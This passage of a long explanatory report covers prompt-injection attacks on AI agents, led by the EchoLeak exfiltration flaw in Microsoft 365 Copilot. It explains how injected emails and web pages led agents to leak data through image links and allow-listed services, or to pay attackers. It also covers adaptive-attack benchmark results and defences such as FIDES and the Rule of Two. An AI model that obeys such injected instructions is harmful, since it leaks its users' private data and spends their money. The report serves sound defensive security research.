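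Eight of the ten findings in the slides received CVE numbers. The gateway's filtering rules did not, and the slides don't explain why. Another carmaker searching the CVE catalogue for problems in the Leaf would therefore find the error in Bosch's chip but not the gateway rule that let the chip's messages reach the steering.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that Nissan has fixed either fault. A Nissan spokesperson declined to give SecurityWeek details of specific countermeasures but said the company would continue to develop and roll out technologies against cyberattacks. PCAutomotive's lead researcher, Danila Parnishchev, said in May 2025 that PCAutomotive had received no indication of a patch, according to newmobility.news. *PT-2025-20888 · Bosch · Infotainment System Ecu*, an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, lists no newer software version that fixes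 the chip.

This does not prove that the cars remain vulnerable. Nissan announced new head-unit software for the 2020 to 2023 Leaf in a series of public bulletins, including *SOFTWARE UPDATE FOR INFOTAINMENT ISSUES* (2023). But *TSB List for the 2023 Nissan Leaf* shows that in January 2024 Nissan retired the bulletin that replaced it and directed readers to a software tool instead, so a later update might leave no public trace. FCA US, by contrast, had to file quarterly counts of repaired Jeeps because its update was part of a safety recall.

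Green Car Reports' *2018-2023 Nissan Leaf EV recalled for cruise control acceleration flaw* noted that the Leaf does not take updates over the air, so owners would probably have to visit a dealer to get any fix. If Nissan corrected only the chip, that would close the route PCAutomotive used, but the gateway would still pass diagnostic commands from anyone who found another way onto the head unit's network. Narrowing the gateway's rules would block those commands however the attacker reached the network.

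## EchoLeak: an email that made an office assistant leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers questions using the employee's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and disclosed the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. The last of Copilot's several protections was an allow-list that permitted too much, like the filter in the Leaf's gateway.

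### From the mailbox to the answer

Outsiders cannot type instructions into a company's Copilot, which only employees can use, but they can email an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how such an email could reach the model.

Copilot uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, ordinary software searches the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history for relevant passages, then adds them to the model's input along with the question. Without this step, the model would have no information about the company's projects. By default, the search included emails from outside the company, so a stranger's message could end up in the same input as a confidential report.

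When an employee asks Copilot about the company's leave policy, for example, its search retrieves the attacker's email if the email looks relevant, even if the employee has never opened it. The attacker cannot choose the question, but the researchers got their test email retrieved for questions on various topics. Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, though they do have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, assumes that they do so at least occasionally.

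The model's input now held the question, the attacker's instructions and the company's private data. According to Ravia, everything in it was exposed, including the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker asked for whatever was most sensitive, so they didn't need to know what secrets the company had.

Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a developer checking its list of tools would have found no obvious way for data to get out. The researchers used Copilot's answer to send the data. A web address can contain extra text, and the server at that address can record the text whenever a browser requests it. If the model puts private data into the address of a link, the data leaves when the user clicks. An image address doesn't need a click, because the browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears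 on the screen.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from untrusted input make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open protected files for it. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the email's sender had no right to read the files and relied on Copilot's permission to read them.

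### Why the protections failed

Microsoft's first protection was a classifier, software trained to recognise prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. The researchers' email got past it because it read like a request to the employee. Ordinary business emails often contain instructions, and a request to gather documents is dangerous only if an AI system might carry it out. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible. He adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train a classifier, and that these are scarce.

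The second protection removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. But the filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link that the chat window would turn into a working one, and it had the same gap for images. This was an ordinary programming oversight, caused by the filter and the chat window using different definitions of a link.

The third was a content security policy, an allow-list of addresses from which the browser could load images. The browser enforces this list no matter what the model writes, so it could not contact the attacker's server directly. However, the list that Ravia published has more than two dozen different entries, and 11 of them cover every address under a domain. One of the approved Microsoft services would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted that service, as the list allowed, and the service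 then contacted the attacker's server.

The researchers' first version of the attack needed the user to click a link, and a later one needed the user to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar website. They kept searching the approved services until they found this route, which required neither. An attacker needs only one unsuitable service, and a long allow-list gives them many to search.

Copilot also normally named the sources of an answer, which might have led an employee to wonder why a stranger's email was among them. But the model selected which sources to name, so the email could influence the selection too.

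Microsoft could repair the link filter by covering the link forms it missed, and the allow-list by removing the unsuitable service. The classifier is harder to repair because nobody can list all the ways to word an instruction.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim Labs published the flaw, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the combination that made it possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the requested data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. For example, an agent with no way to send data out may still write a misleading answer, but the attacker doesn't receive the company's files.

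Microsoft intended the classifier to remove untrusted content, or at least the malicious part of it, and the link filter and allow-list to stop data from leaving. It did not try to remove Copilot's access to private data, and could hardly have done so, because employees use Copilot to search their own files.

None of these measures removed an ingredient completely. Outside emails still entered the model's input unless the classifier blocked them, and answers could still make the browser contact any address on the list. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to detect, say, 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker who fails can reword the email and send it again. Willison advises users to avoid combining the three ingredients.

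Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot never use emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, which they argue would make EchoLeak fail by design. Copilot might then miss something relevant, such as a customer's email about the project. They also estimate, without having run experiments, that stricter limits on the addresses a browser may contact would have stopped the automatic leak, as would human approval for outside content. They do not think that marking outside text as untrusted in the model's input would have stopped it alone.

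Companies may already have been able to keep outsiders' emails away from Copilot. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. But Ravia, from the same group, wrote that to the best of the group's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. In both accounts, Copilot was exposed in its default configuration, which most companies probably used.

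The trifecta covers only data theft. A malicious email could make an assistant delete the user's mail if the assistant has a deletion tool, even without access to private data or a way to send data out. So developers who remove one of the three ingredients still have to consider what other harm the agent's tools could do.

### Exploitation and repair

There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, and Aim Labs reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025. Outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft for this information, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

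Microsoft repaired the service in May 2025, about four months after the report. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had nothing to install, unlike the Jeep's owners. Microsoft's notice does not describe the changes. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict external communication in certain contexts. These changes would make this leak harder, but they would not give the model a reliable way to identify the source of the instructions it processes.

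Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while analysts at the US government's vulnerability database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could also alter some data, and the analysts disagreed on both points. Microsoft and the analysts agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high.

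Willison lists 14 reports of similar leaks from before EchoLeak, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the change when they call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a working product, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, as far as anyone knows. According to Aim Labs, it was new in that the victim didn't have to direct the assistant to a malicious document and the attacker could take any data in the model's input.

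### The same leak in other products

Vendors fixed almost all of the earlier leaks on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Researchers then found other routes, several of which used domains on allow-lists. In September 2025, for example, researchers at Noma Security found that Salesforce's allow-list for its AI agent still included a domain whose registration had expired. They registered the domain and received customer data there.

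Breached.company's *The lethal trifecta strikes* describes similar data leaks that researchers reported in four products between 7 and 15 January 2026: IBM Bob, the email app Superhuman, Notion AI and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* covers two of them in more detail.

Superhuman's leak closely resembled EchoLeak. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and instructions in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an outside party. The app could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains also hosted Google's online forms, which can store data sent in a web request. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

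By default, Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. That service accepts file uploads from any customer, so an attacker with an account could have the agent upload the victim's files to that account. An address on an allow-list is therefore unsafe if an outsider can collect data through it, even if it belongs to a trustworthy company.

Microsoft had another leak of this kind in May 2026, in a newer product called Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to the user's inbox without approval. The user already had access to the data in them, but the messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening a message made the user's mail program request those images. This way, an attacker could obtain links that download files without a login. Microsoft had closed EchoLeak's route a year earlier, but this agent reached outside websites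 through a different program.

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft announced another information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives it a severity score of 6.5, partly because it required user action, and lists it as fixed and not exploited. The notice does not explain how the flaw could leak data, so it may or may not have worked the way EchoLeak did.

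### The attacks reported in July 2026

The clearest repeat in July 2026 was a leak in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which remembers facts from a user's past conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks with a fixed rule that let Claude open only addresses the user had typed or a web search had returned, so that it could not build an address containing private data and then visit it. Willison (2026) admired this design in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* but reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap.

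The rule correctly blocked addresses that Claude made up, but an exception let Claude open links on pages it had already visited. An attacker could put a set of links on a page and learn information from which ones Claude opened. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by removing the exception.

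Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within about ten days of each other, and attributed all four attacks to the same flaw. The attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, doesn't fit EchoLeak's pattern well. It required another browser extension, already running on the user's computer, to forge a click that started one of the assistant's built-in tasks. The attack didn't need an email or web page to manipulate the model. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, according to The Hacker News (2026). The failure was more like a brake unit accepting a forged message, because the assistant never checked where the click came from.

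Adversa AI, a security company, also lists attacks on ChatGPT's connections to other apps and on agents' stored memories. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on such connections. One click on a tampered link created a new agent with access to the victim's connected apps, such as mail and file storage. The click also changed the permission settings so that the agent would never ask before reading, writing or deleting. This attack had all three ingredients but, unlike EchoLeak, needed a click.

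Zenity went further at the Black Hat conference in August. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that the company used an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post to turn five AI browsers against their users, who didn't have to click anything.

By then OpenAI had begun to offer Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts the third ingredient by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. OpenAI states that the mode does not stop ChatGPT from reading injections, which could still make an answer wrong. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approves of the mode because fixed software applies the limits, so an attacker cannot remove them by persuading the model. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's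 head of security described the mode as a tool for people at higher risk, who would accept losing some features.

### Injections on live websites

Criminals have also begun to put instructions for AI agents on real websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on two such campaigns, which the security company Zscaler found and described in July. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them, and hid the instructions from human visitors.

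One site posed as the documentation for a programming library. It had instructions telling coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with the payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker also used the site to try to cheat human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and had instructions telling agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative version and rank it first.

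Zscaler then ran its own agent on the sites in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, using 26 language models. The agent made the payment with four of the models. Two models classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one.

These campaigns are real attempts at crime, but the payments Mascellino reports took place in Zscaler's tests, and he names no victim whose own agent paid. The payment scam also didn't need the lethal trifecta, because the attacker wanted money rather than data. It could work on an agent with no access to private files, as long as the agent could make payments.

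One report from the same month may describe an actual theft. AI Agent Store (2026) summarises what it calls a live incident write-up by the security company Mitiga. In that account, a job applicant's take-home coding exercise contained hidden instructions, and a coding agent working on it collected the keys to a cloud computing account and sent them out in under two minutes. The summary could also describe a demonstration, so it is weak evidence of harm.

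The public record for 2026 contains many successful demonstrations, at least two criminal campaigns and little confirmed damage. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". He predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and that August he still hoped the year would end without one. The lack of known victims is only somewhat reassuring, because a successful leak can be hard to notice. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee targeted in EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

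## Tests of training and filtering models against injection

Splitting an agent into separate parts takes work and makes the agent less useful. Developers would have little reason to do it if a model reliably ignored instructions in the emails and web pages it reads. AI companies have trained their models to resist injection, and the newest models resist most attacks in most tests. But measured attack success rates still range from zero to above 90%, depending on who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

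### Three ways to harden an agent

The easiest defence is to put markers around untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it, but the model may still misidentify the source of the text. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models seem to identify the source of a passage more by its style than by the markers around it.

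Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI does this partly by training a model called GPT-Red to find injections that work, then training its other models to resist them.

Developers can also add a classifier that checks incoming text, like the one that failed in EchoLeak, or one that checks the actions an agent is about to take. All these methods rely on a model's judgement, unlike rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model.

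### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers usually tested such defences on fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that this is misleading, because a real attacker can study a defence and keep revising the attack until it works. The 14 authors, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some attacks came from programs that revised each attempt based on the defended system's response. The team gave these programs plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, regardless of expense. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

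Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO were defences that changed the model's instructions. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign changed its training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor were classifiers, while Data Sentinel and MELON ran a check that attackers supposedly didn't know about. RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, and the others to stop prompt injection.

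The researchers tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with planted injections. They used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for all seven. The adaptive attacker was a program that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the table gives the share of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
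|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a trained model, but the adaptive attacker raised that rate to 96%. On other tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also bypassed Data Sentinel every time.

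Part of the increase in the table comes from the number of attempts, since the fixed attack was a single template while the adaptive attacker had 800 tries. But it rarely needed that many. When it succeeded against a defended Gemini, the median number of attempts before the first success was 14 to 46, depending on the defence.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. Filtering can therefore make an agent less useful too, which weakens the objection that separation reduces usefulness more than filtering does.

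Some combinations of model and defence reduced the risk. With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting lowered that to 47%.

The contestants beat all 40 of their challenges, though most of their submissions failed. MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, but it didn't stop every attack. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already found the same pattern in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing each of eight defences more than half the time.

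### Rates for the models of 2026

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist fixed attacks better. The main independent test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests to attack AI agents. It uses attacks that worked in those contests, and the attacker cannot adapt them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, reports 8.5% for 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

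The results for Fable and Astra are only roughly comparable, because Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks for one and 1,810 for the other, and tested Astra with safeguards on but Fable without those specific to prompt injection. The benchmark also changes over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. By September the rate for the same model was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

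OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red. In its indirect injection test, 0.21% of attempts succeeded against Astra and 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports these figures as averages per attempt but doesn't state how many attempts GPT-Red had in each scenario or whether it could revise them. Since OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, a different attacker might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

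The highest recent attack success rates come from Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, which learns from its attempts on the test scenarios. For the original coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded on the same scenarios. In both tests, Opus 5 had its reasoning mode on and ran without Anthropic's probes, which are classifiers that check tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

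The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. The probes reduced this to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. For an attacker with 200 tries, the probes mostly increased the number of tries needed to succeed.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice them.

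In the stronger Shade test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. All the successful attacks involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of the requests because Anthropic uses a classifier to pass it requests related to hacking. So a safeguard against hacking sent users' work to a model that was easier to inject. With Fable 5.1's successor, most applications still pass flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

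Shade succeeded far less often when the agents worked by clicking and typing in a graphical interface. Only two of its 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic's own browser test reused attacks from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacker could not adapt to Fable 5.1. With ten attempts in each of 110 environments, 2.64% succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and none succeeded with them.

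Willison describes two more tests in which every attack failed. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its programming agent, in auto mode, where a classifier decides which actions may proceed without the user's approval. The test included 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, though it is unclear from the published summary whether the attackers could adapt. In the other test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the models in Anthropic's September tests.

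### A 1% chance, repeated

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed eventually. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are usually not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. This makes the attacker's true chance of success lower than the formula gives. In an extreme case, a model might always fail in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. Its average failure rate would be 1%, but an attacker who made 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario would have only a 1% chance of success.

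The original Shade test shows a milder version of this. With probes on, 0.39% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, 200 of them would have beaten about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade beat only 11. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100 in an earlier Gray Swan test. With independent attempts, the rate for 100 would have been 99%.

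An attacker who learns why one attempt failed can improve the next, so a success rate measured on early attempts underestimates the rate on later ones. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the program attacking Data Sentinel did poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them.

Attackers can also reuse an injection that works. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Those attempts are far from independent, because they use the same text and may reach the same model. An attacker who can test emails on their own copy of a product needs only one that works, and it may then succeed against many victims on the first try.

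### Whether rare is good enough

Those who favour hardening alone can argue that no protection is perfect and that the usual alternative, asking the user to approve each action, works badly. Willison reports a study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, which people get tired of reading. If an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse and attackers get few attempts, a small risk may also harm users less than losing the features that separation would remove.

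Willison still doesn't trust AI systems to protect against prompt injection, because their behaviour can vary from one run to the next. He wants fixed limits on which files and network connections an agent can use. Tests also cannot establish that a model is safe. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most fail to break a defence, and a stronger attacker may succeed later. When Gray Swan improved its attacker, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% on the same scenarios. Anthropic itself described an earlier rate of 1% as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

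Fixed rules can fail too, as the Leaf's gateway and Copilot's list of approved addresses did. But engineers can check and correct them, while nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that no wording will make it follow instructions from an untrusted source.

Developers can combine hardening with fixed rules. Hardening reduces how often an injection takes control of the model, and the rules limit what the attacker gains when one does. Hardening also helps with attacks that rules can't catch. A rule can stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger, but it can't detect whether an injected instruction has distorted a summary the user asked for. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft combines marked text and classifiers with FIDES, a system that uses fixed rules to restrict where data may go.

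Adding more classifiers gives weaker protection. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat its probes and its action classifier separately, because the probes check what enters the model and the classifier checks what the agent tries to do. This should help, and no attack got through both in Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1. However, Nasr and colleagues got past several classifiers at once in their own tests. They did not test designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted input, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They added that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

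Willison concluded from the 6,000 failed emails that training had made attacks much harder, but he still would not recommend deploying an agent if a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

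## Capability gating: rules that decide which tool calls are allowed

Capability gating means deciding in advance which tool calls an agent may make and enforcing that decision outside the model, which limits what a successful injection can achieve. A runtime monitor, which is ordinary software between the model and its tools, usually does the enforcing. It checks each tool call the model requests against fixed rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user.

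Writing the same rules into the model's instructions is much less effective. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 proposed actions five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Repeated runs on the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

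### What a monitor can check

The simplest rules depend only on the tool's name. A monitor might let an assistant search mail but never delete it. The Leaf's gateway worked in roughly the same way, checking a message's identifier but not its contents. But a rule that allows all email allows a message to an attacker as well as a reply to a colleague.

A monitor can also check the arguments of a call, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. This is easiest when an argument has only a few possible forms, and much harder for operating system commands, because an attacker can write the same command in many ways. Jing tested 15 families of disguised commands in a benchmark of 313 cases, which also included normal work and deliberate faults. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no protection and 7.7% of the time with the full system. Removing the operating system's sandbox,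 which limits what a program can access however the command is written, raised the rate to 30.8%.

Sometimes the tool and its arguments aren't enough to show whether a call is safe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that is safe to send if its text came from a public document, but unsafe if it came from a stranger's document and a secret file. The paper's monitor, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. Before the agent sends an email, FORGE traces those influences back to their sources. One of its rules blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. This rule automatically checks for Willison's lethal trifecta. FORGE can also refuse a call if something required is missing from the record,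 such as an approval.

A monitor protects only against calls that pass through it, and it needs accurate information about where data came from. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover unsafe actions that the rules permit, and the Leaf's gateway had this problem. The monitor's code can also have errors. Jing found four defects in his, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design.

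### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test that designers can apply before they write any detailed rules. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should either start a new session with an empty context partway through or run under human supervision or another reliable check.

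Meta applies this to a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The bot has all three properties, so a spam email could make it forward private messages. Its designers could guard against this by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, letting it write only to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft.

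The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but also covers harm other than data theft, because its third property includes any change the agent can make.

An agent may change its permissions during a session if the order is safe. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose external communication before it opens internal systems. Any injection it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but could not make the agent send private data out.

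Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. An agent that follows it can still give a misleading answer, and a user may approve a request without reading it. The rule also doesn't suit some popular uses, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions.

### How FIDES labels data

Microsoft's FIDES tracks individual pieces of data while the agent works, whereas the Rule of Two treats all of an agent's input in a session alike. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two trust labels for each piece. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The software around each tool attaches the labels when the tool returns data.

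When the agent combines data, FIDES labels the result untrusted if any source is untrusted, and restricts access to people allowed to read every source. Software can't reliably tell which parts of the context a model used, so FIDES labels the model's output as if it were derived from everything in that context.

Before a tool runs, the monitor can block a consequential call if untrusted input has influenced it. It can also block any call that would send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. This second check alone would not stop an injection from causing a call, but it would limit what the call could leak.

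The second check is useful even without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could reply to him without asking.

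The first check can block ordinary work. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager. As soon as the agent reads the emails, its context becomes untrusted, and the monitor blocks it from sending anything.

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then issue a tool call to send the variable's contents to the manager without having read them, so only the user's request has influenced the choice of tool and recipient. If the text needs summarising first, FIDES can use a second model that has no tools, as in a dual-model design.

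Costa and colleagues use labels to track the data an agent passes to a tool, but they accept that an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. Preventing this leak would amount to banning almost every visible call after the agent had read anything private, which they consider too restrictive.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that puts everything in one context. The table shows how many injections succeeded, after they corrected cases AgentDojo had misjudged, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

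| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every injection for both agents, but with them on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average. The gap was 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the variables. But FIDES with GPT-4o still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, especially in banking and Slack.

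Some of those failures were intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks forbid when the file is untrusted. Other failures came from mistakes by GPT-4o, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that brought untrusted data into its context.

The test used a fixed attack template, a method that Nasr and colleagues showed to be misleading. That matters less here than for a trained model or a classifier, because rewording an email doesn't change its label. A real attacker would look for mislabeled data, a rule that permits too much or an error in the monitor. The test could not measure how common wrong labels are, because the researchers had applied the untrusted label to every field that AgentDojo's attacks use. They also did not count injections that only altered the text of an answer.

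Labelling is harder in a product. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. One missing label could let a stranger's text through both checks without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

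Microsoft also worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service, to label what agents read there. Content from public repositories gets the labels "public" and "untrusted", and content from private ones gets "private" and "trusted". These labels would stop a known attack in which a stranger's comment on a public project made an agent publish private code. But they would not flag malicious text copied into a private repository.

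### Relative security

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) goes beyond benchmarks and proves that, for several simple designs, whole classes of attack cannot leak data. The proofs require a precise definition of a secure agent.

The classical standard is noninterference, which for an agent means that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends. Useful agents often break this rule on purpose. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the times its user is free reveals part of a private calendar, so it violates noninterference even when it works as intended. Developers could instead list what the agent may reveal, but they would have to write one for every task.

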